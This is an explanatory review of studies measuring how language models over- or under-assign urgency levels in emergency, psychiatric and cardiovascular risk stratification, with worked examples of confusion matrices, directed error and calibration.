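# Over-assignment of high-risk labels by language models in clinical risk stratification: causes and detection

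## Graded risk scales and the two directions of error

Clinical risk stratification means sorting patients into ordered levels of risk or urgency. Triage nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, and doctors do it when they decide who needs a scan that day. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also assign a level based on a description of a patient. The level they assign is often too high, an error called over-assignment.

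Suppose a person's depression has deepened over the past month, but they still eat and go to work, have no thoughts of harming themselves, and have a routine appointment in two weeks. A psychiatrist might want them seen within a week, while a chatbot given the same facts might tell them to see someone in the next day or two. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) put cases of this urgency to 15 chatbots, mostly in March 2026. The advice was too urgent in 80.4% of trials, usually by one step, from "within a week" to "within 24 to 48 hours". Urgent appointments are scarce, so this error can do harm when repeated, even if one such answer looks harmless.

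### What a level is for

A level matters because staff act on it. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives the example of a triage nurse who tells a colleague, "I need a bed for a level-1 patient". The colleague knows at once, without further explanation, that the patient is unstable. In other systems, the level also sets a maximum wait. Under the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023), category 1 patients get immediate attention, and the maximum waits for categories 2 to 5 are 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The College also intends the scale to direct each patient to the right treatment area.

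Graded judgements of this kind are common in the rest of medicine. Psychiatric staff may rate a patient's suicide risk as low, moderate or high, and the rating affects how closely they watch the patient. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the leg estimates how likely it is before any test (the pretest probability) and uses the estimate to choose between a blood test and an ultrasound scan.

### The Emergency Severity Index

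The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level scale that emergency departments use to rate acuity, or how urgently a patient needs care. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, created the scale in 1998, and 94% of American emergency departments now use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association.

The nurse works through four questions in order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. If so, the patient is level 1 and the nurse stops there. The second is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. Any of these makes the patient level 2, which includes anyone who is actively suicidal. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the visit will take. Two or more make level 3, one makes level 4 and none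 makes level 5. A blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one type because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and considers a more urgent level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

The lower half of the scale reflects how much care a patient is expected to need more than how much danger they are in. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that doesn't. A model that assigns this patient level 3 has over-triaged, but it may only have overestimated the number of tests needed.

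The direction of an error on the ESI is also easy to misread, because a more urgent level has a smaller number. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared the ESI levels from seven models with those that physicians had assigned in a Greek emergency department. For Claude Sonnet 4 the average difference was −0.46, which means the model's levels were nearly half a step more urgent than the physicians', although the minus sign can look like under-triage. The caption of their results table describes negative values as "higher triage scores", which is correct only if "higher" means more urgent.

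### The four-level scale

Advice to the public usually needs a simpler scale, running from staying at home to going to the emergency department. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used four levels, labelled A to D. The psychiatric study used the same letters but worded the levels differently.

| Level | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
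|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home | Self-care, or keep the routine appointment already booked |
| B | See a doctor within weeks | Assessment within one week |
| C | See a doctor within 24–48 hours | Assessment within 24–48 hours, with a safety plan for the interim |
| D | Go to the emergency department now | Call 911 or go to the emergency department now |

The two versions define level B differently. Someone who should see a doctor in about three weeks is a B in the left-hand column but closer to an A in the right-hand one. Moving from B to C can cut a wait of several weeks to two days in the left-hand column, while in the right-hand column it shortens a wait of at most one week. Error rates at level B from the two studies therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

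*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopts the left-hand wording and adds that the levels reflect resources as well as timing. Level C means an outpatient clinic can deal with the problem. Level D means the patient needs emergency department resources, such as imaging, monitoring or immediate treatment.

### Too high and too low

Nobody can measure a patient's true acuity directly, so every study has to pick a level to treat as correct, called the reference label. Nedos and colleagues used the level recorded by the physician on duty. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians rate each vignette, a short written patient case, using clinical guidelines. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model write each vignette to fit a preset level, and then collected ratings from 50 clinicians as a check.

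Over-assignment means giving a patient a higher risk level than the reference label, and under-assignment means giving a lower one. In triage, these errors are usually called over-triage and under-triage. Only one kind of error is possible at each end of a scale. On a scale from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), every mistake about an A patient is over-triage and every mistake about a D patient is under-triage.

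Researchers calculate the directed error by scoring the levels from A = 1 to D = 4 and subtracting the reference level from the assigned level. A level B patient assigned to level C scores +1, and a level D patient assigned to level C scores −1. On the ESI, the subtraction must be reversed so that a positive value still means over-assignment. An average near zero can mean that a model makes few errors, or that it makes many in both directions and they cancel out.

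### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true risk level, how many cases received each assigned level. It therefore shows separately the cases rated too high and those rated too low. The invented example below covers 200 patients and three risk levels.

| True level | Assigned low | Assigned medium | Assigned high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 35 | 7 | 140 |
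| Medium | 2 | 28 | 20 | 50 |
| High | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 36 | 200 |

Each row shows how the model labeled patients of one true risk level. Of the 140 people who were truly at low risk, 98 were labeled low, 35 medium and 7 high, so the model over-assigned 30% of them. It did much better in the bottom row, where 9 of the 10 people who were truly at high risk received the high label. When the top level is an emergency, this share, 90% here, is the emergency sensitivity.

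Each column shows the patients who received a given label. The model labeled 36 patients high-risk, but only 9 of them were; another 20 were medium-risk and 7 were low-risk. The share of patients with a label who truly belong to that level is its positive predictive value, which for the high-risk label is 9 out of 36, or 25%. A report that gave only the 90% figure would make the model look excellent, even though a nurse using its labels might have to find beds for 27 patients who were not high-risk.

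Overall accuracy in this example is 67.5%, which does not show that 62 of the 65 errors were too high. Weighted kappa does not show the direction of error either. It measures agreement beyond chance on an ordered scale and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version that Nedos and colleagues used, the penalty for a two-level disagreement is four times that for a one-level disagreement. But the penalty depends only on distance, so it is the same for a patient placed one level too high as for a patient placed one level too low.

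### Prevalence, discrimination, calibration and cut-offs

Four more terms help explain why a matrix looks the way it does, and one example can illustrate them all. The Emergency Nurses Association describes a 45-year-old with pain and swelling in the lower left leg after a 12-hour car journey. We can imagine a doctor who sees 100 patients like this.

Prevalence is the share of patients in a group who are truly at a given level. If 15 of the 100 patients have a clot, the prevalence of clots is 15%. In a group where clots are rarer, a smaller share of the patients the doctor labels "probable clot" will have one, even if the doctor's judgement is no worse. Prevalence also matters in test sets. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage*, drew 2,000 cases from hospital records, but the sample included few patients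 at ESI level 4 and none at level 5, so their test could not show how far the models over-triage the mildest cases.

Discrimination is how well someone ranks sicker patients above less sick ones, whatever labels they use. The doctor discriminates well if the 15 patients with clots are mostly near the top of the doctor's ranking.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a doctor gives each patient in a group a 20% chance of having a clot, about 20 in every 100 of them should turn out to have one.

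A cut-off is the level of risk at which the label changes to the next level. A doctor might order a scan for anyone whose chance of a clot is above 10%, while a more cautious colleague with the same estimates might scan everyone above 5%. The colleague will scan more healthy people, although the two doctors rank their patients identically and are equally well calibrated. Over-assignment can therefore come from a low cut-off alone, but it can also come from poor ranking or from probabilities that are too high. Counting the labels that were too high does not show which of these is the cause.

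### How a language model becomes a classifier

A classifier assigns each case one label from a fixed set. Hospitals have long used purpose-built ones, such as scores that add up points for age and symptoms. A language model is a general program that responds to text with text, and researchers turn it into a classifier by writing instructions, called a prompt.

The *AcuityBench* prompt contains only the definitions of levels A to D, the case, and a request for a single letter. Linzmayer and colleagues ran it five times per case and kept the most frequent answer. Following clinical convention, they broke ties in favour of the more urgent level, which shifts the labels slightly toward higher urgency before errors are counted.

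Weilnhammer and colleagues used a separate model to rewrite each vignette as a message from the patient or a relative, typically 500 to 600 words long. They then gave the chatbot this message and the level definitions. The chatbot had to return a label, a short rationale, a summary of the risk, recommended next steps and its confidence (low, medium, high or unknown).

Some prompts don't define the scale. Nedos and colleagues told their models to apply the ESI without giving its rules, so the models had to rely on their training. They also asked for a referral clinic and a prediction of whether the patient would be admitted, all in a fixed format, and discarded between 2.1% and 9.6% of cases, depending on the model, because the output didn't fit that format. Inputs also vary. Gaber and colleagues gave models either the symptoms and personal details that a patient at home could provide, or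 the same text plus vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure.

A model can also reply in ordinary sentences instead of choosing from a list of levels. In both *AcuityBench* and the psychiatric study, a second language model converted these replies into levels using written rules, but the rules differed. Linzmayer and colleagues based the level on the main recommendation in the reply, while Weilnhammer and colleagues based it on the most urgent action. A reply that mainly advises a routine visit but also proposes an urgent assessment could therefore count as level B under the first rule and level C under the second.

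With a points score, a hospital sees the number and chooses the cut-off. A language model that returns only a letter has in effect already applied a cut-off that no one at the hospital chose. The level definitions constrain this cut-off a little, since they specify timing, such as "within 24–48 hours", but they don't specify how much risk should put a patient at each level. A stated confidence doesn't replace the missing number either, because "high" confidence in level C is not a probability that the patient belongs at level D.

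## Measured over-assignment in psychiatric and emergency triage

Researchers can infer a chatbot's cut-offs between urgency levels by giving it many cases of known urgency and recording the levels it picks. When Weilnhammer and colleagues did this with psychiatric vignettes, 763 of the 786 errors were over-triage, meaning the chosen level was too urgent. Studies of real patients have also mostly found more over-triage than under-triage, but the imbalance is smaller, and some models mainly under-triage.

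### Psychiatric vignettes

Two consultant psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a type of risk, such as depression with self-neglect or psychosis with danger to other people. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote four cases, one at each level from A to D. The same model reviewed the cases in a separate call, and one of the psychiatrists then checked all 112.

Each level has the same number of cases, so a chatbot that picked levels at random would make as many errors in one direction as in the other. The mix of cases therefore can't explain an excess of errors in one direction.

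Weilnhammer and colleagues gave every case once to each of 15 chatbots from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 1,680 trials, 1,674 produced a usable answer.

| True level | Trials | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 420 | 194 | 226 | not possible |
| B (within one week) | 419 | 82 | 337 | 0 |
| C (within 24–48 hours) | 420 | 220 | 200 | 0 |
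| D (emergency) | 415 | 392 | not possible | 23 |

The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies but gave the right level to only 19.6% of level B cases, worse than random guessing. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2512 each got all 28 level B cases wrong. For cases below the emergency level, none of the chatbots' 1,259 answers was too low.

The mean directed error was +0.47, or about half a level too urgent. More than half of the answers were correct and 94.9% of the errors were by a single level, which kept the average from being larger.

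In all 23 missed emergencies, which came from only nine vignettes, the chatbot advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the same vignette, which described a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten too little for five days, had barely slept and could not stay safe without supervision. The reason given for the lower level was often that the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. The chatbots seem to have relied on a few well-known signs of an emergency and given too little weight to a general collapse in someone's ability to look after themselves.

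### Which chatbots over-triaged most

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.73 between the two rates, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). The five chatbots that over-triaged most each caught all 28 emergencies. One of them, GPT-5.4, gave too urgent a level to 76% of the cases below emergency level.

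The trade-off between missed emergencies and over-triage is weak, though. Grok-4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each missed only one emergency, yet they had the lowest over-triage rates for non-emergency cases, at 36% and 42%. Qwen3-235B missed eight emergencies and still over-triaged 58% of non-emergency cases, about the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which missed no emergencies.

Qwen gave level C to 24 of the 28 level B cases, which was too urgent, and to 8 of the 28 emergencies, which was not urgent enough. It could err in both directions because a four-level scale has three cut-offs, and a model can be strict at one and lenient at another. These errors partly cancel in an average, and Qwen's mean directed error was +0.37, one of the lower figures in the test.

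Newer chatbots were not consistently more accurate. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro but fell by 2.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and by 5.4 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The prompt may have caused the over-triage. It told the chatbots that they were doing triage and defined an emergency level, which could have made them more likely to flag danger. To check this, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test in April 2026 without the definitions. They asked for one sentence of advice, including when the person should be seen, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert the advice into a level.

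Over-triage persisted, falling only from 45.6% of all trials to 39.6%, while under-triage stayed at 1.4%. Level B still had the lowest accuracy, at 29.8%. Some of the remaining over-triage could come from the conversion, which was based on the most urgent action in each reply. However, two human coders agreed with the model's conversions 81.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

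Other changes to the set-up made little difference. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point when GPT-5.4 wrote the patients' messages instead of Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers sent the same message three times, the chatbot chose the same level every time in 91.1% of cases. Over-triage remained the more common error when they scored the answers against clinicians' ratings instead of the preset levels.

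The researchers accessed the models through a programming interface, so the results may not apply to consumer apps, which add their own instructions and safety filters.

### Emergency department records

Hospital records are a harder test because they are often incomplete and were not written to fit a particular triage level. Nedos and colleagues tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Each model received the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if staff had recorded them.

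All seven over-triaged on average. The table reverses the sign of the published figures, so that a positive number means too urgent.

| Model | Mean directed error (ESI levels) | Exact agreement with physicians | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.0 | +0.74 | 34.2% | 0.261 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.67 | 36.7% | 0.304 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.46 | 48.0% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.38 | 43.6% | 0.465 |
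| GPT-5 Thinking | +0.26 | 39.5% | 0.258 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +0.22 | 59.4% | 0.467 |
| GPT-5 Instant | +0.15 | 40.1% | 0.176 |

The paper's abstract lists a kappa of about 0.467 and an accuracy of 61.7% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek. The Claude Sonnet 4 figures appear to be mistakes, because the results section lists its kappa as 0.402, and a separate comparison on identical patients also puts it clearly below DeepSeek.

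GPT-5 Instant has the smallest average error but the worst kappa. It disagreed with the physicians about roughly 60% of patients, so many of its errors must have cancelled out in the average. DeepSeek's average error is nearly as small, but it made far fewer errors.

Nedos and colleagues also asked each model whether the patient needed to be admitted to hospital. Judged against the physicians' decisions, Qwen and DeepSeek made three to five times as many false admissions as missed ones. GPT-5 Thinking missed more admissions than it wrongly predicted, even though its ESI levels were too urgent on average. A model can therefore overestimate how urgently a patient needs to be seen while underestimating the need for admission.

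*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, also found more over-triage than under-triage. It tested a prompted language model on 10,030 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised American hospital records. The model over-triaged 29.5% of patients, assigning them too urgent an ESI level, and under-triaged 13.1%. Over-triage made up about 69% of the errors, compared with 97% in the psychiatric test. Nearly all of the over-triage was by one level.

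Heerschap and colleagues also tested a version of the tool with added triage rules. Over-triage fell slightly to 27.4%, but under-triage more than doubled to 29.8%. Even without the rules, the tool placed 67.1% of the most urgent patients (ESI level 1) at a lower level, almost always level 2.

Nurses also over-triage patients. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% of patients received the wrong ESI level, with 3.3% under-triaged and the other 28.9% over-triaged. The over-triage rate is close to that of Heerschap's prompted model, but the comparison is rough because the nurse study judged whether the recorded levels were right, while Heerschap and colleagues treated them as the correct answers. If some of the levels Heerschap and colleagues used were already too high, a model that assigned even higher ones would be further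 from the patients' real needs than its error rate suggests.

### Real triage conversations

In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of 1,057 conversations between nurses and patients instead of written records, which contain what a nurse chose to note down. The conversations were recorded at three South Korean hospitals in 2022. The models had vital signs only if someone mentioned them aloud.

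South Korea uses a five-level scale that resembles the ESI. The researchers excluded the sickest patients, at levels 1 and 2, because asking for their consent could have delayed treatment. They counted level 3 as urgent and levels 4 and 5 as non-urgent, and compared each model's answer with the nurse's.

Of the two prompts tested, the basic one asked only for a triage level. The longer one included an example of each level and instructions to infer severity from the conversation when vital signs were missing. If the severity was still unclear, the model was to choose a level that reduced the risk of under-triage.

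| Model | Non-urgent patients called urgent: basic prompt | Longer prompt | Urgent patients called non-urgent: basic prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7% | 57.8% | 9.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.9% | 54.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.4% | 23.3% | 88.6% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 66.9% | 32.1% | 10.8% |

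With the basic prompt, some models overestimated urgency and others underestimated it, even among models from one company. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled most non-urgent patients as urgent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash missed nearly nine in ten urgent patients.

With the longer prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from rarely over-triaging to over-triaging two-thirds of non-urgent patients. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 73.8% to 73.5%, so anyone tracking accuracy alone would have missed this. The prompt's warning about under-triage may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the increase, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 over-triaged less with the same prompt. The examples in the prompt may also have shifted the models' cut-offs.

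Lee and colleagues also looked at the 62 patients for whom GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other but not with the nurse. The models rated 26 of these patients as too urgent and 36 as not urgent enough. These counts are weak evidence of which error is more common, because a case was included only if all three models made the same mistake, and Gemini 2.5 Flash over-triaged only about 33 patients in total.

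Half of the 26 over-triaged patients had minor injuries and had mentioned pain or bleeding. The models also treated head injuries as urgent regardless of severity. Among the under-triaged patients, 12 had come from another hospital or an outpatient clinic, and the reason for the referral never came up in the conversation. The models apparently rated urgency too high when patients used alarming words and too low when the conversation left out an important fact.

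### A moderation tool and suicide-risk posts

Over-assignment also appears in software not designed to sort patients. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) uses 516 posts collected in May 2026 from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist assigned each post to one of four levels: "indicator" (no clear personal risk), "ideation" (passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress), "behavior" (active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method) and "attempt" (a past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis).

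The researchers then ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which labeled 69 of the 123 "behavior" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts as "attempt".

Companies use moderation tools to screen text for content that breaks their rules. A moderation tool returns scores for categories such as self-harm. Unlike a prompted chatbot, it receives no instructions, definitions of clinical levels or request for advice. Krishnan and colleagues combined three self-harm scores and set cut-offs by hand to convert them into levels. A higher cut-off for "attempt" would have produced fewer false "attempt" labels, so the result partly reflects the researchers' choice. But better cut-offs could not have removed every error, because the scores of neighbouring levels overlapped heavily.

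Prompted models did better when they received definitions of the four levels. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the psychiatrist on 59.1% of posts, and most of its errors were off by one level. The moderation tool agreed on 49.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the prompted models, because the same psychiatrist labeled the posts and wrote both the level definitions and the prompt.

Not all of the prompted models erred upward, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 118 of the 212 "attempt" posts too low, even with an instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *TRUSTMH-BENCH* that models specialised for mental health tend to underestimate the severity of suicide risk.

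### Tests published since August 2026

Tests of newer models show that over-triage persists but is not universal. *CARE-Bench*, a test of triage advice for patients published in August 2026, includes several models released after the psychiatric study. When prompted, GPT-5.5 over-triaged 39.4% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 over-triaged 33.1% and under-triaged only 4.8%. Gemini Pro over-triaged 11.2% and under-triaged 42.8%.

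Prompting lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's over-triage rate from its default of 42.4% to 21.2%, but raised its under-triage rate from 5.6% to 14.9%.

Some differences between older and newer studies could come from the methods rather than the models. *ALLMTS* (2026) helps separate the two by running two earlier triage methods on the same model, GPT-5.2, with the same 50 scenarios. Gaber and colleagues' method over-triaged 24% of cases and under-triaged 18%, while the other method over-triaged 20% and under-triaged 10%. The most common mistake was to call an urgent case an emergency. With only 50 scenarios, the four-point difference in over-triage amounts to two cases.

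A bias toward the middle of the scale can also cause a model to over-triage mild cases. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six models predict an Emergency Severity Index level at five points during a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The predictions clustered at the middle levels, and the models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers. Such a bias also makes severe cases look less urgent, unlike a general tendency to err upward.

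Zhu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on 4,041 conversations generated from real emergency records. Claude Fable 5 matched the recorded ESI levels best. But they measured only under-triage and overall agreement, not over-triage, so their results don't show whether these models still overestimate urgency.

### Vignettes and real records compared

Vignettes give the clearest evidence that missing information does not fully explain over-triage. Weilnhammer and colleagues required each message to contain every fact needed to choose the right level, and over-triage was still common. With real records, it is often impossible to tell whether a model misjudged the facts or never had them. In Thessaloniki, for example, the models received only a short written summary of patients whom the physicians had seen in person.

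Errors run in both directions much more often in real records than in the vignettes. This may be partly because important facts are missing from real records, as with the referred patients in South Korea. It may also be partly because the vignettes were too clear-cut, since the instructions for writing them required the facts to justify the level clearly.

The two kinds of test also measure different things in emergencies. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of psychiatric emergencies, while the tool that Heerschap and colleagues tested gave the top level to only about a third of the patients who needed it. Level D covers everyone who should go to the emergency department now, while the ESI also separates a level 1 patient from a level 2 patient. A model could correctly send both to the emergency department and still fail to identify which of them needs the first free bed.

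## Tasks and formats in which models assign too low a level

The same model can over-triage a set of cases when it chooses from a list of levels and under-triage them when it writes a reply. In April 2026, Linzmayer and colleagues ran 12 models on the *AcuityBench* cases in both formats. Nine of the 12 over-triaged more often than they under-triaged when they chose a level from A to D, but all 12 under-triaged more often when they answered as they would answer a patient.

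### One set of cases, two answer formats

The cases come from five public collections and include conversations with chatbots, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, synthetic messages to a doctor's office, and vignettes. Five emergency physicians rated each case that didn't already have a suitable label, which was most of them. The comparison uses only the 527 cases with a single agreed level, leaving out those that the physicians disagreed about or placed between two levels.

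Half of the 527 cases are emergencies, which no model can over-triage, so the over-triage rates are lower than they would be with an even mix of levels. The table shows five of the 12 models, and its last row gives the lowest and highest rates among all 12.

| Model | Letter: too urgent | Letter: not urgent enough | Reply: too urgent | Reply: not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
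| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |
| Range, all 12 models | 5.5–31.3% | 2.5–27.7% | 2.3–8.0% | 14.0–35.7% |

Over-triage fell and under-triage rose for every model. When the two formats gave different levels for the same case, the reply gave the less urgent level 91% of the time, on average across the models. GPT-5.4 was right in 77.2% of cases in both formats, so its accuracy does not show that most of its errors changed direction.

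In emergencies, the replies often opened with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor or going to urgent care, and gave reasons to go to the emergency department only later. The same pattern helped in mild cases, where a calm reply is usually right. Pooled across models, replies were more accurate than letters at levels A and B but less accurate at levels C and D.

GPT-4.1, which converted the replies into levels, could have caused the shift if it tended to label them as less urgent than they were. Linzmayer and colleagues checked this by labeling 132 replies themselves. GPT-4.1 agreed with the two human raters 74.8% and 83.8% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 73.3% of the time. On average, its labels were very slightly more urgent than theirs, so it probably did not cause the shift.

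The effect was much smaller in the psychiatric test, where over-triage fell by only six percentage points when the chatbots gave advice without choosing a letter, and under-triage did not rise. One likely reason is that those chatbots had to say in a single sentence when the person should be seen, which left little room for a mild opening. The *AcuityBench* models could write at length and were not asked about urgency in the forum posts and chatbot conversations. The two studies' different rules for converting replies into levels may also have contributed. Neither study measured what patients would do after reading the reply.

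### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

A model can still miss emergencies when it is forced to choose a letter. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it through the public website on 9–11 January. They worded each prompt as a message from a patient and asked for an explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence score. They entered every vignette in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to getting care.

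The results for vignettes with one correct level were:

| True level | Answers | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (monitor at home) | 128 | 64.8% | not possible |
| B (doctor within weeks) | 128 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C (doctor within 24–48 hours) | 160 | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D (emergency department now) | 64 | not possible | 51.6% |

Across the whole table, 119 of ChatGPT Health's answers were too urgent and 43 were not urgent enough, so it over-triaged more often than it under-triaged, like the chatbots in the psychiatric test. But it missed many more emergencies than they did. The study became known for these misses, shown in the bottom row, in which the tool told patients with an emergency to see a doctor within a day or two.

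The 51.6% figure comes from two scenarios. The tool under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. The tool recognised these in all 128 answers. Across all six scenarios, it under-triaged 17% of answers. Neither percentage estimates how often the tool would miss a real emergency, since that depends on how many real emergencies resemble the asthma case.

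The explanations in the asthma answers suggest that the tool chose too low a level because it gave more weight to the absence of well-known danger signs than to the signs that were present. They emphasized that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not using extra muscles to breathe. But the version with test results also reported a raised carbon dioxide level and a sharply reduced peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out), which together with low oxygen indicate that breathing may soon fail. Chatbots in the psychiatric test seem to have made a similar mistake when they chose a lower level because a patient had no active suicidal intent.

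Reassuring information lowered the level in other cases too, sometimes correctly. Half of the vignettes included vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results, and half gave only symptoms and history. For patients who could safely stay at home, the tool over-triaged 95.3% of the cases without these data and 34.4% of those with them. But all five missed cases of ketoacidosis included the data. Several of the explanations described the patient's normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring, although other results in the same message met the criteria for an emergency.

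In vignettes where either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable, the recommendation also shifted more often when friends or family had played down the symptoms (13.3% of answers) than when they had not (3.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most of the shifts were toward less urgent care. They found no significant effect of such comments on under-triage in the cases with one correct level.

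### Replies to the ChatGPT Health test

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by the British medical news site Pulse, said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives a more detailed criticism. It compares the prompt to an exam because the tool had to choose one letter, rely only on the information in the message and answer even if it would normally have asked a question first. The paper argues that a single letter can't express a graded recommendation, and that models behave differently when they choose from a list than when they write freely.

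The paper also cites work by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who found that in open-weight models, internal features that respond to medical content were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter. This supports the idea that the choice of letter can differ from the model's reading of the case, but it does not show whether the chosen level will be too high or too low.

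*AcuityBench* suggests that removing the letter choice from the ChatGPT Health study would not have reduced under-triage. All 12 models gave less urgent advice when they could reply freely, including GPT-5-mini, which the study log lists as the model behind ChatGPT Health. GPT-5-mini's under-triage rate rose from 16.5% when it answered with a letter to 28.6% in conversation. The comparison is imperfect because Linzmayer and colleagues did not test the ChatGPT Health product itself.

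A stronger objection is that the models weren't allowed to ask questions. *AcuityBench* also judged a single reply, so it can't show what happens when a model asks a question and gets an answer. A tool that asked the asthma patient about peak flow, for example, might have chosen a higher level. But when the vignette already included the peak flow, the patient was still under-triaged in 13 of 16 answers, so a lack of information can't explain most of these errors.

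Two tests of general-purpose chatbots also found under-triage at least as common as over-triage. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT under-triaged 10.0% of cases and over-triaged 7.8%, and the gap was wider for Gemini (15.6% and 8.9%) and Doubao (22.2% and 11.1%). ChatGPT's two rates differ by only two answers out of 90, but the results are still far from those of the psychiatric test, where nearly every error was too urgent.

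The other test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged about as often as it over-triaged, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% of cases and over-triaged 7.3%. Both studies counted some answers as having no explicit triage recommendation, so the chatbots were apparently answering in free text. The results would then fit the pattern in *AcuityBench*, although different cases and scoring rules could also explain them.

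### Risk categories that come from a formula

Triage levels depend partly on judgement, but some risk categories come from a fixed calculation. European heart guidelines use a formula called SCORE2, which estimates someone's chance of having a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. It uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and two cholesterol measurements. Cut-offs that vary with age then convert the percentage into one of three categories: low-to-moderate, high or very high. Patients with certain conditions, such as diabetes or existing artery disease, are categorised without the formula.

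In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that had to assign risk categories from memory. Each model read 30 vignettes in Portuguese and the same 30 in English. Ten of the 11 underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. GPT-5 chose too low a category in 33.9% of cases and too high a category in 3.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly balanced, at 23.3% too low and 20.0% too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, at 10.0% too low and 26.7% too high.

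The mix of cases made underestimation more likely, because 12 of the 30 patients belonged in the top category, where the only possible error is downward, and only five belonged in the bottom one. But the mix can't explain why all 11 models' percentage estimates were also too low on average, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, which could be due to chance.

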